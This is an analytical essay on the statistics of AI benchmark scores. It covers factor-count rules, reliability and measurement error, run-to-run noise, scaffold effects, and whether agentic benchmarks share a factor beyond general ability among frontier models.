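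Different rules for counting factors can explain why studies report very different numbers of them. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight factors among 60 models and 44 tasks, using the eigenvalue-above-one rule and a requirement that the factors together explain 85% of the variance. With that many models and tasks, the largest eigenvalue would typically be about 3 even if the tasks were unrelated, so eigenvalues can easily exceed 1 by chance. Maimon and colleagues present eight factors as a useful level of detail and do not claim that it is the only correct number.

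*Risky Business* reports that parallel analysis has consistently done better than the simpler rule in comparative studies, but it needs a large sample. *A systematic approach to identify and evaluate missing data patterns and mechanisms* (2020) describes a test of parallel analysis on simulated data with a known number of components and some missing values. With 1,000 cases, it found the right number at least 95% of the time in all 36 conditions. It did so in 31 conditions with 250 cases, and in only 14 with 100 cases.

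### How many models a correlation needs

Factor analysis starts from correlations, which are imprecise in small samples. A correlation r among n models can be converted to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a 95% confidence interval of z ± 1.96/√(n − 3). Converting both limits back gives the interval for r. For r = 0.5 and n = 12, z is 0.549 and the margin is 0.653, so the limits are −0.104 and 1.203, which convert back to correlations of −0.10 and 0.83.

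| Models | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 8 | −0.32 to 0.89 |
| 12 | −0.10 to 0.83 |
| 24 | 0.12 to 0.75 |
| 96 | 0.33 to 0.64 |

With 12 models, a correlation of 0.5 is compatible with both no relationship and one as strong as in the pooled studies. Removing a date trend reduces precision as much as losing one more model would, because n − 4 replaces n − 3 in the standard error.

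A study needs about 29 models for an 80% chance of distinguishing a true correlation of 0.5 from zero. Finding a group factor is harder because it requires comparing correlations. In the earlier example of an agentic factor in a narrow sample, agentic tests correlated at 0.63 with one another and at 0.26 with other tests. If those two correlations came from separate samples, distinguishing them would take about 73 models per sample. Far fewer frontier models are available at any one time.

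These figures also assume that the models are independent, but releases from one developer are not. *CogBattery* (2026) factor-analyzes 54 models from 23 families and computes confidence intervals by resampling whole families instead of single models. This is the right approach for frontier data too, although the intervals become unreliable with only a few developers.

### Why a second factor is easy to miss

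In the sample of 96 configurations on 12 benchmarks, Zhu found a first eigenvalue of 9.53 and a second of 0.91. Parallel analysis required the second to exceed 1.57, so it kept one factor. But the eigenvalues for 12 benchmarks add up to 12, which leaves only 2.47 for the other eleven components, and a second factor would have needed 64% of that remainder to be kept.

Dobriban and Owen (2017) discuss this problem, known as shadowing, in *Deterministic parallel analysis*. Shuffling turns all the variance in the data into noise, including the large part that belongs to the first factor. The eigenvalues of the shuffled data are then too large to be a fair comparison for the second factor.

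Shadowing can hide a substantial factor. Suppose the 12 benchmarks from the earlier calculations, each with a squared loading of 0.8, include four agentic tests that share half of their specific variance. In the wide sample, the second eigenvalue is only 0.40. Shuffled data with 12 tests nearly always have a second eigenvalue above 1, so parallel analysis would miss the agentic factor however many models the sample contained. At u = 0.3, the second eigenvalue rises to 1.38, which would satisfy the eigenvalue-above-one rule but is still below the threshold of 1.57 that applied to Zhu's 96 configurations.

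A result of "one factor retained" means only that no second factor was large enough to pass a demanding test, not that one number describes the models. With ten or twelve leading models, the result means very little.

Dobriban and Owen propose estimating the first factor, subtracting it, and looking for further factors in what remains. In the example, an exact subtraction would leave the four agentic tests correlated at 0.5 with one another and the other eight uncorrelated. The largest remaining eigenvalue would be 2.5, well above the largest-eigenvalue threshold of 1.79 for Zhu's sample. Removing model size from Kearns's data had a similar but milder effect. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, and the number of factors that passed parallel analysis rose from five to six, although the sixth passed only narrowly.

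Subtracting the first factor has drawbacks. The analyst has to estimate it from the same scores, which creates the negative correlations that appeared in Krakauer's residuals. In Dobriban and Owen's simulations, subtraction found hidden factors more often, but the number it found varied more from one data set to the next. Subtraction also can't make up for a lack of models. With 12 models and 12 unrelated tests, the largest eigenvalue is typically about 3, so even the example's eigenvalue of 2.5 would look like chance.

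Specifying the group factor in advance avoids the need for factor-counting rules, but small samples still distort estimates of its loadings. *What are the consequences of ignoring cross-loadings in bifactor models?* reports simulations that fitted a general factor and group factors together. Estimates of the group loadings were accurate with 500 or more cases and too low with 200 or fewer. An agentic factor that appears weak in a small sample of frontier models may therefore be stronger than estimated.

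## Separating real differences from measurement error

Two benchmarks that measure the same ability can rank the leading models differently, because random error is large compared with the gaps between those models. A low correlation between benchmarks among the leading models therefore doesn't show that these models lack a general factor, or that their developers trained them for different kinds of work. To distinguish real differences from error, an analyst has to know how much of the spread in scores would recur if the measurement were repeated.

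### How error hides a shared ability

The share of the spread that would come back is the reliability of a test:

reliability = true variance / observed variance

A model's true score is the average it would get over endless repeats. The observed variance is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors.

Suppose a test has an error with a standard deviation of 5 points, so the error variance is 25. Among models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the test's reliability is 400/425 = 0.94. Among leading models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the same test has a reliability of only 9/34 = 0.26.

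If two such tests measure the same ability and their errors are independent, the correlation between them equals their reliability. They correlate at 0.94 in the wide sample and at only 0.26 among the leaders, although a single ability determines every true score. The calculation is the same as for a narrow range of ability, except that here the part of each score specific to one test is entirely measurement error.

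*Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up software, reports three complete runs for each of eight agents, which is enough to calculate reliability for real agents. The error variance of a single run averages about 6 and the true variance among the eight agents is about 54, so a single run has a reliability of 0.90. Among the three agents in fifth to seventh place, the true variance is about 0.9 and the error variance 4.9, so the reliability is only about 0.15. An estimate from three agents is rough, but their order was different in every run, while the same agents came first, second and last each time.

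### Run-to-run noise and the choice of tasks

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of error. Run-to-run noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The other kind arises because a benchmark contains only one sample of the many equally suitable tasks.

Every model attempts the same sample of tasks, so if the sample is hard, every score falls and the gaps between models barely change. The sample skews the comparison only if it happens to suit one model better than another. Rerunning the benchmark can't reveal this, because the tasks stay the same. In Wang's example, one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52, and each model repeats its own answers on every run. The second model still isn't reliably better, because another 100 questions could easily have reversed the order.

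Comparing two models question by question removes the noise from question difficulty they share, and averaging over repeated runs removes much of the rest. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. If two models score about 50% and the analyst treats their scores as unrelated, a gap must reach 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing the questions lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. On most benchmarks Wang examined, run-to-run noise in paired comparisons was larger than noise from the choice of questions, so extra runs are usually worthwhile.

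Scores on agentic benchmarks vary considerably from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of their agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model choose the most probable next token every time, did not remove the variation. The runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these small differences led to different ways of solving the task. In their power analysis, which *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites, detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36.

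### Correcting for unreliability

Spearman devised a correction in 1904 that estimates what the correlation would be without error:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

In the example, this gives 0.26/0.26 = 1, which is correct. Unlike the correction for restricted range, it still describes only the leading models, because it removes measurement error without widening the group.

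The correction for measurement error is hardly usable with few models, however. For an observed correlation of 0.26 among ten models, the 95% confidence interval is −0.44 to 0.76. Dividing both limits by 0.26 widens it to −1.7 to 2.9, which extends beyond the possible range of −1 to 1 in both directions.

The reliability is uncertain too. The usual way to estimate true variance is to subtract the error variance from the observed variance. In the example, the observed variance should be 34, but in samples of ten models it would typically fall between 10 and 72. In about a third of samples it would be less than the error variance of 25, so the estimated true variance would be negative and the correction would be impossible to calculate.

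Reducing the error before calculating any correlations is safer. If all the error in the example is run-to-run noise, averaging 4 runs raises the reliability among the leaders from 0.26 to 0.59, averaging 10 raises it to 0.78, and averaging 25 raises it to 0.90. If 9 of the 25 units of error variance come from the choice of tasks, no number of runs can raise the reliability above 0.50, and going higher requires adding tasks to the benchmark.

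### How well tests agree about close models

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tested whether scores on some benchmarks can predict which of two closely ranked models does better on another. They used the scores Artificial Analysis had published for nine benchmarks by 18 November 2026. For each benchmark, they ranked recent models by the other eight and took pairs from the upper half that were within three places of each other. They estimated each model's ability from the other benchmarks and checked whether the model with the higher estimate also did better on the benchmark left out.

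With four benchmarks as input, the prediction was right for 68.6% of the pairs. With all eight it was right for 70.6%, or 71.1% when closely related benchmarks counted for less. Guessing would give 50%, so these close models differ in something that the benchmarks share. The median gap on the left-out benchmark was 6.5 points, more than run-to-run noise usually produces, so some of the wrong predictions probably reflect real differences between the benchmarks.

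In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) gave eleven agents four attempts to find and repair hidden security flaws in each of 250 software repositories. The top four agents finished within three points of one another. The researchers also fitted a model with one ability per agent and one difficulty per task, and the uncertainty intervals for these four agents' abilities overlapped.

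The benchmark has a public set and a held-out set of tasks, so we can compare two samples of the same kind of work.

| Agent | All 250 tasks | 100 public tasks | 150 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 64.8% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 67.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 63.8% | 64.5% |

Scores on the two sets correlate at 0.93 across all eleven agents, but at −0.18 among the four leaders. Four agents are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the sets contain somewhat different mixtures of flaws. But if scores on two halves of one benchmark can correlate this poorly among the leaders, a similarly poor correlation between a coding test and a mathematics test is weak evidence that the two require different abilities.

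### Ceilings

A benchmark loses reliability as the leading models approach its maximum score. On the S-shaped curve that relates ability to success, a small gain in ability raises a model's chance p of solving a task by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). The run-to-run variance on that task is also p(1 − p). For models of similar ability, and counting only run-to-run noise, this leads to a simple rule:

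true variance / error variance = s² × the sum of p(1 − p) over all tasks

Here s is the standard deviation of the models' abilities, in the units of the curve. With 500 equally hard tasks and s = 0.2, if the models solve about 50% of the tasks, the sum is 125, the ratio is 5, and the reliability is 5/6 = 0.83. If they solve about 97%, the sum falls to 14.6, the ratio to 0.58, and the reliability to 0.37. The random error in the scores is smaller at 97%, but the true differences between scores shrink much more.

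The rule also implies that a task every model always solves adds nothing. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tests twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. All twelve answered 143 questions correctly and none answered another 5 correctly, so more than a third of the questions could not separate any two models.

The tasks that separate models are also the noisy ones. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent, with the same setup, on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Dropping unstable tasks to make a benchmark look more consistent would remove much of its information about how models differ.

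Lin and Lin tested how reliably a one-answer lead near the maximum score predicts which model will lead next time. They used saved answers from MathArena, where models had taken three mathematics competitions four times each. They split the four sets of answers into halves in all six possible ways. In the first half, they looked for pairs of models that had both scored at least 171 out of 180 and differed by one correct answer. The same model led in the second half in 24 of 32 cases, and the order reversed in the other eight. The six splits reuse the same answers, so these are not 32 independent tests. A one-answer lead predicts the next leader better than chance, but it is wrong about a quarter of the time.

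### Mixed settings and scaffolds

Scores collected from developers' announcements add another kind of error, because developers test their models in different ways. Lin and Lin gathered 5,371 such scores on 148 benchmarks and removed 38 benchmarks whose scores came from conflicting settings. For the same models and target benchmarks, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings rose from 0.794 to 0.815. The removal also changed the mixture of benchmarks, so conflicting settings may not account for the whole gain. The gain is small, but this sample covers a wide range of models, and the same inconsistencies would matter more among leading models, whose true scores are closer together.

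Errors from settings can be correlated across benchmarks. A developer that reports every score at maximum effort raises all of its model's results, which makes benchmarks correlate more and the general factor look stronger.

On agentic benchmarks, the scaffold can matter more than the model. Bjarnason and colleagues tested the same models with two scaffolds, a minimal one called nano-agent and another called R2E-Gym. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview, whose developers had used R2E-Gym in training, solved 31.4% with nano-agent and 34.4% with R2E-Gym. Devstral-2 led by 32 points with nano-agent and by half a point with R2E-Gym.

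Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tried to separate the two contributions by treating an agent's ability as a sum:

chance of success = σ(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)

The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. They fitted this equation to public results on four coding benchmarks. If a model appears with several scaffolds and a scaffold with several models, the equation can estimate a separate ability for each. It can then predict how a model will do with a scaffold it hasn't been paired with.

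The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had estimated abilities within 0.33 of one another. The scaffolds ForgeCode and Claude Code differed by 1.48. An advantage of 0.33 raises a 50% chance of success to 58%, while an advantage of 1.48 raises it to 81%. If these estimates are right, changing the scaffold could easily reverse the order of the leading models.

Many of the scaffold estimates are unreliable, however. Of the 72 scaffolds, 46 appear only once in the data, so the equation cannot separate the scaffold's effect from that of the one model it was used with. Ge and colleagues note that scaffolds seen once with a strong model tend to get high values.

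The equation predicts new pairings well. On SWE-bench Verified, it gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure 93% of the time, compared with 85% for a prediction based only on how often other agents had solved the task. As another check, Ge and colleagues estimated the abilities of models that had all used one scaffold, Terminus 2, on Terminal-Bench. These estimates correlated at 0.974 with those from the full equation. But the average model had only about three scaffolds, including Terminus 2, so the two sets of estimates share much of their data.

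This supports a simple sum less than it seems to. Ge and colleagues predicted held-out results almost as accurately when they used the larger of the two abilities instead of their sum, so their data can barely distinguish the two rules. They also warn that the sum may stop working as developers train models together with specialized scaffolds. Bjarnason and colleagues' results already contradict the sum. On the equation's scale, switching from nano-agent to R2E-Gym lowers Devstral-2 by about 1.2 and raises DeepSWE-preview by about 0.1, but a sum would require the same change for both.

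A comparison of models therefore needs at least two scaffolds, ideally the developer's own and a neutral one. *DeltaSelect* (2026) reports that the Terminal-Bench leaderboard now lists some models with both kinds. If the order of two models depends on the scaffold, their agentic scores do not show which model is better.

### Which tasks each model solves

Models with equal total scores can still differ on individual tasks. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared many models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. Any two models with accuracy above 60% gave different answers to 16–38% of the questions on MMLU-Pro and 17–32% on GPQA. They conclude that models with similar accuracy answer different questions correctly, and that this can't be noise because the prompts were fixed and the models always chose their most probable answer.

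Neither conclusion follows from these numbers. Yang and Wang counted a disagreement whenever two models gave different answers, even if both were wrong. Two models with 70% accuracy could fail on exactly the same questions and still disagree on up to 30% of all questions.

Fixing the settings doesn't rule out noise either. A model that gives two answers nearly equal probability will choose the same one every time under fixed conditions, but a trivial change in wording could switch its answer. In long tasks, even fixed conditions don't guarantee the same result. *WatchPoint* (2026) reports that 11.5% of 980 web-development tasks switched between pass and fail across two equivalent runs of one model at temperature 0.

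Repeated runs can separate noise from real differences. Run each model several times on every task, and calculate two rates. The first is how often one run of model A and one run of model B have different outcomes on the same task. The second is how often two runs of the same model do, averaged over A and B. If a model's runs are independent of one another and p is its chance of passing a given task, then

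rate between models − rate within models = average of (p of A − p of B)²

Suppose two models both score 70% and get different results on 30% of tasks. If two runs of the same model also differ on 30%, the right-hand side is zero, so both models have the same chance of success on every task and their disagreement is all noise. If two runs of the same model differ on only 10%, the right-hand side is 0.20, so the models' chances of success on a task typically differ by about √0.20, or 45 percentage points.

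Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined repeated runs by 26 models on 228 tasks in METR's time-horizon data. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent and a model's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a person. This difference doesn't by itself show that models have different strengths, because some tasks may be harder for every model than other tasks that take a person equally long.

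CWE-bench allows a more direct comparison. In four attempts at each task, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and Astra solved 17 that Opus never did. Some of this is luck, since an agent can fail all four attempts at a task it sometimes solves. Opus passed 132 tasks on every attempt, 66 on some attempts and 52 on none. A standard model of how success rates vary across tasks (a beta distribution), fitted to these counts, predicts that two separate sets of four attempts by Opus would each solve about 11 tasks that the other set never solves. The same calculation gives about 8 for Astra. Luck would therefore explain about 20 of the 50 tasks, and most of the other 30 probably reflect differences between the agents that would appear again in new attempts.

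A repeatable difference can come from something other than ability. Opus ran in Claude Code and Astra in Codex, so their scaffolds may explain part of the difference. Safety filters may explain another part, since CWE-bench counts blocked requests as failures.

The differences would count as specialization only if each model also did better on a recognizable kind of task. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out that no agent leads in all ten classes of security flaw. Opus and Astra each lead three outright, Gemini 4 Argon leads two, Muse Wonder leads one, and Opus and Muse Wonder tie for the lead in the tenth. But four equally good agents would each lead two or three classes by chance, and each class contains only 17 to 40 tasks. A better test would split each class's tasks in half and check whether the same agent leads both halves.

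## Testing whether agentic scores share a factor

Across models of very different strength, agentic scores mostly follow the general factor, with a small amount of shared variation that the factor does not capture. For frontier models, published results are too incomplete to show whether agentic scores still correlate, and some pairs of leading models rank in a different order on different agentic tests.

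### What each possibility predicts

Scores on agentic tests could relate to one another in three ways. They could reflect the general factor, as exam scores do. They could share a group factor, so that a model good at one kind of agentic work tends to be better at other kinds than its general ability predicts. Or they could be largely unrelated, with success on each test depending mostly on skills particular to that test.

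Three average correlations distinguish these possibilities: a among agentic tests, b between agentic tests and exams, and c among exams ("exams" here means all non-agentic tests). If the tests share only general ability, any two correlate at the product of their loadings, so

b = √(a × c)

An agentic group factor raises a, so b is less than √(a × c). If the agentic tests have little in common, b still equals √(a × c), but a is low because the tests' loadings are low.

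The table continues the earlier example, in which general ability explains 80% of the variance on every test. In the second row, agentic tests also share half of their specific variance. In the third, general ability explains only 50% of the variance on agentic tests. The leaders have a spread ratio of 0.3.

| Possibility | All models: a | b | c | Leaders: a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
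| General factor only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Agentic group factor | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Separate ways | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

A low correlation between two agentic tests among the leading models fits both the first and third rows, so it means little unless exam scores correlate more strongly across the same models.

### Two tests with opposite verdicts

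Zhu ran the most careful published test, using a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. Zhu calls four of the twelve benchmarks economic, and all four are agentic. They are GDPval (in which judges compare models' work on professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1, and two customer-service tests, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. Of 548 configurations (each a model at one effort setting), 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

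The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. This is close to the first row of the table.

Zhu wrote down four hypotheses and their thresholds 59 minutes before capturing the data. The results were as follows:

- The first of three extracted factors would account for more than half of the common variance. It accounted for 74.5%.
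- Release date would predict at least 30% of the variance in that factor, and removing the date trend would lower its share by at least 15 points. Date predicted 50.5%, but the share fell to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points, so the second part narrowly failed.
- After date adjustment, the economic benchmarks would form a factor of their own. Parallel analysis kept only one factor, so this failed.
- Several factors would predict held-out economic scores better than a single index. They did, with one type of prediction method.

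The near miss on the date trend means little. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, and Zhu chose the 15-point threshold after misreading Kearns's results. With only one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points.

The 74.5% probably also understates the general factor's dominance. The squared loadings of the three factors sum to 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, for a total of 10.45. But the second eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is only 0.91, which limits the variance any second independent direction can carry. The fitting method must therefore have placed its first axis away from the strongest shared direction. If the three-factor model fits well, that direction carries at least 83% of the common variance. Zhu's own variations also give higher shares, 90.2% with one configuration per model and 94.5% with rank correlations.

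When Zhu extracted three factors despite the rule, the economic benchmarks separated from most of the others. The table shows their date-adjusted loadings on the factor Zhu describes as agentic, and those of the four other benchmarks that loaded most on it.

| Benchmark | Zhu's category | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | Economic | 1.01 |
| GDPval | Economic | 0.84 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Scientific coding | 0.82 |
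| AA-Omniscience | Academic | 0.69 |
| τ³-Banking | Economic | 0.54 |
| τ²-Bench | Economic | 0.50 |
| AA-LCR | Long documents | 0.34 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Academic | 0.32 |

Terminal-Bench Hard is an agentic test, so its high loading supports the agentic label. The loading for AA-Omniscience is harder to explain, because it is higher than that of either customer-service test even though AA-Omniscience tests factual recall and penalizes made-up answers. The two versions of Terminal-Bench are also very similar, and a factor can largely reflect what two near-duplicate tests share. The bootstrap intervals for the loadings are wide, ranging from 0.10 to 0.78 for τ²-Bench. These results hint at an agentic factor, but it needs testing on new data.

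### Why several factors can predict better when only one passes

Zhu's prediction test works like this:

1. Set aside one economic benchmark as the target.
2. Split the 96 configurations into five groups, and fit a three-factor model to the other eleven benchmarks using four of the groups.
3. Predict the target scores of the fifth group in two ways, from the plain average of the eleven benchmarks and from the three factor scores.
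4. Rotate through the groups, and compare the average squared errors.

Refitting the factors each time keeps a model's own scores from helping to build the factors that predict it. The plain average explained 77.1% of the variance in held-out economic scores, and the three factors explained 80.8%. Compared with the plain average, the three factors reduced squared error on standardized scores by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The reduction was 0.026 for GDPval, 0.028 for Terminal-Bench, 0.056 for τ³-Banking and 0.038 for τ²-Bench, where the interval included zero.

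A small gain is possible even if only one factor exists, because a plain average of eleven benchmarks measures that factor imperfectly. If every pair of benchmarks correlated at 0.79 through one factor, the average would explain 77% of the variance in a held-out benchmark, as Zhu found, and a perfect measure of the factor would explain 79%. The three factors explain slightly more than 79%, which suggests some real extra structure, but a better measure of one factor could produce a gain as large as the lower end of Zhu's interval. A perfect measure would also explain more than 79% if the economic benchmarks depended on general ability more than the others do.

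The two results are compatible because weak but real factors can fail parallel analysis and still pass the prediction test. Parallel analysis keeps a second factor only if it is large, while extra factors can pass the prediction test by consistently lowering the error by a few hundredths.

The extra structure isn't necessarily agentic, because the three factors improved predictions more for the eight other benchmarks, by 0.048 on average, than for the economic ones. Zhu also didn't hold out all four economic benchmarks together, so the prediction for Terminal-Bench v2.1 could use scores from GDPval and Terminal-Bench Hard.

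The result also depends on the prediction method. Ridge regression and elastic net, which use a weighted sum of the inputs, predicted all four targets better from several factors than from the single index. Random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, did better with the single index on all four, by 0.23 and 0.18 on average. Trees need many cases to approximate a weighted sum, and here they had fewer than 80 configurations. Even with the single index as input, the tree methods were less accurate than ridge regression. The linear result therefore deserves more weight, but it is less secure than a fully preset test because Zhu's plan did not specify a method.

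### How wide Zhu's sample is

Not all of the 96 configurations from the frontier leaderboard are frontier models. They include Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, and a version of Qwen3.6 27B that answers without step-by-step reasoning. Zhu also grouped a larger set of 409 configurations by factor score and found two tiers. The 302 in the lower tier averaged 13.7 on Artificial Analysis' general index, and the 107 in the upper tier averaged 37.1. The leading models scored far above both averages. According to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), the top three models that July were within three points of one another, and the third scored 57.

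Two rough calculations, neither of them Zhu's, estimate how much narrower the range of scores is among frontier models. The first uses a later snapshot of the same leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, from late October 2026, in which 83 configurations of 41 models scored between 2 and 59. With each model at its best setting, the standard deviation is 16.6 points for all 41 models and 4.2 for the top ten, so the ratio u is about 0.26.

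The other estimate uses the date trend, a straight line through release dates that explains 48% of the variance in Zhu's dominant factor. If the 96 configurations were spread evenly over the 15 months to July 2026, and ability rose by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the standard deviation of their ability would be about 7 points. The ten leaders of September 2026 had a standard deviation of 2.0, which gives a u of about 0.27. The release dates could easily have been uneven, but the two estimates agree.

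With a u of about 0.26, Zhu's average correlation of 0.79 would fall to about 0.20 among the leaders, even if the structure of ability stayed the same. The extra factors, which are negligible for ranking all 96 configurations, could also matter nearly as much as general ability for ranking the top ten. In the full sample, the index accounts for 0.77 units of variance in an economic score and the extra factors for about 0.04. Narrowing the range reduces the first figure to 0.77 × 0.26², or about 0.05, but leaves the second unchanged if the extra factors are unrelated to general ability.

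### Pooling thirty agent benchmarks

A leaderboard with four economic benchmarks provides little evidence about agentic work as a whole. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer et al., 2026) combines public results with new runs to cover 30 benchmarks, 343 models and 221 scaffolds. It sorts the benchmarks into five groups: programming, research and reasoning, enterprise workflows, use of websites and desktop programs, and function calling (choosing the right software tool and giving it the right inputs). Some of the benchmarks aren't agentic, such as Humanity's Last Exam and the mathematics competitions in the research and reasoning group.

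For each group, they estimated every model's ability from its results on individual tasks, using the S-shaped curve of the Epoch Capabilities Index but with the same slope for every task. They used each model's best scaffold on each benchmark and standardized the abilities within each group. They then ran a principal component analysis on the 55 models with ability estimates in at least two groups. The first component explained 54.8% of the variance, and reaching 80% took three components. If every pair of the five groups were equally correlated, the first component's share would correspond to a correlation of about 0.43, far below the 0.79 in Zhu's sample.

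Missing data could explain much of this difference, which otherwise looks like evidence that agentic work is divided into separate abilities. Where a model had no results in a group, Krsteski and colleagues gave it the group's average ability. Strong models are therefore sometimes treated as average, which weakens every correlation. If each model has results in k of the five groups and the gaps are random, the true correlation is multiplied by (k − 1)/4. An observed correlation of 0.43 would then correspond to a true one of 0.58 if models had results in four groups, and 0.87 if they had results in three. Krsteski and colleagues do not report how many entries were missing.

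The problem is worse in their analysis of single benchmarks, where the first component explained only 25.0% to 33.5% of the variance. Krsteski and colleagues conclude that no single ordering of models underlies the benchmarks. At most 22% of the 4,732 cells in their largest table (169 models by 28 benchmarks) can contain a real score, based on the number of agents tested on each benchmark. Ten of the 30 benchmarks have results for only five agents. With so many randomly chosen cells set to the average, the first component would explain only about 25% of the variance even if every benchmark ranked the models identically. Stricter versions of the analysis used as few as nine benchmarks but also filled gaps with the average.

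The real gaps are not random, because some groups of benchmarks come from one source and cover the same models. These corrections are therefore approximate, but they show that the low shares are not reliable estimates of how weakly agentic abilities are related.

Ceiling and floor effects weaken correlations further. The best result on each function-calling task, averaged over tasks, is 0.97, which leaves little room for strong models to differ. HarveyAI-Lab, a legal benchmark, gives an agent credit only if its work passes every check, and just 0.17% of attempts do. The average attempt passes 29% of its checks, so a score that gave partial credit would separate the agents much better.

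Another result from the same data favours a general factor. Krsteski and colleagues estimated one ability per model from the whole collection and compared the resulting ranking with the Epoch Capabilities Index, finding a rank correlation of 0.84 across 74 models. Some benchmarks contribute to both rankings, which raises the agreement, but a ranking based largely on agentic work was still close to the general one. The match was about as close for specific skills, at 0.85 for programming and 0.84 for mathematics.

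### An index with an agentic axis

Instead of looking for an agentic factor in a table of correlations, researchers can build an index with several abilities and see whether one of them turns out to be agentic. A Bayesian extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index, published in September 2026, gives each model four abilities. Each benchmark has four positive loadings, a difficulty, and a floor g for the score expected from guessing:

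expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(weighted sum of the four abilities − difficulty)

The abilities add up, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The developers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. The agentic ability is tied most closely to SWE-Bench Pro (a software engineering test), the Remote Labor Index (which uses real freelance projects), and GBAEval.

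The agentic axis is interesting because nobody assigned benchmarks to it in advance. However, only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the average test-taker had about six, which is very few for estimating four abilities. Several different sets of axes also explained the data about equally well.

The developers therefore added two assumptions, or priors. The data also include results from groups of people, and the first assumption requires groups with more expertise to be at least as good on every ability as groups with less. The second is that each new model in a family will probably improve on the last, by more if more time has passed. Without these assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes, and adding only the first did not fix this. With both, all ten runs agreed on the axes when there were four, but split again when there were three.

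The positions of 18 older or smaller models still differed between the final runs, but only on the agentic axis. The positions of the frontier models did not change. For frontier models with few scores, though, the estimate of agentic ability depends partly on the assumption that a new release improves on its predecessor.

The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a single index did, and most of the improvement remained without the two assumptions. This is good evidence that a single index doesn't adequately describe all the test-takers in the data. But the test-takers include people, who usually do well on abstract puzzles and badly on graduate science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. Some of the improvement must come from separating people from models, so the comparison can't show how many abilities distinguish frontier models from one another.

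### The leading models of late 2026

The Remote Labor Index seems to show a large agentic advantage for one leading model. It measures how often an agent's work on a freelance project is at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 met that standard on 41.3% of projects, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

General ability could explain the gap without an agentic factor, because Fable 5.2 also leads Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index, by 174 to 169. The effect of a 5-point lead depends on the benchmark's slope. With the slope Epoch AI gives for ARC-AGI, a model 5 points above one that scores 21% would score 43%. With WeirdML's shallower slope, it would score 28%. These figures are illustrations, since neither slope was estimated for the Remote Labor Index, but they show that general ability could account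 for anything from about a third of the gap to all of it.

Other agentic tests do not show the same advantage. AA-Briefcase, which uses simulated office projects, gives each model an Elo rating that rises as its work does better with judges and on grading criteria. Artificial Analysis rates Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1811, Opus 5.5 at 1796 and Fable 5.2 at 1781. The intervals for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 overlap slightly, so the two are about level on this test, although Fable 5.2 scores twice as high on the freelance projects. Gemini 4 Carbon led the general index in late October but ranks 14th on AA-Briefcase, with 1733, in a list that counts each effort setting separately.

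Similar reversals occurred earlier in the year. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Claude Fable 5 at 1818 on GDPval and GPT-5.5 at 1531. On the usual Elo scale, that gap implies judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 84% of the time. Yet both models score 83% on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, each in its own developer's scaffold.

| Leading models | Agentic test with a gap | Agentic test with no gap or the reverse order |
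|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | GDPval: 1818 and 1531 | Terminal-Bench v2.1: 83.1% and 83.4% |
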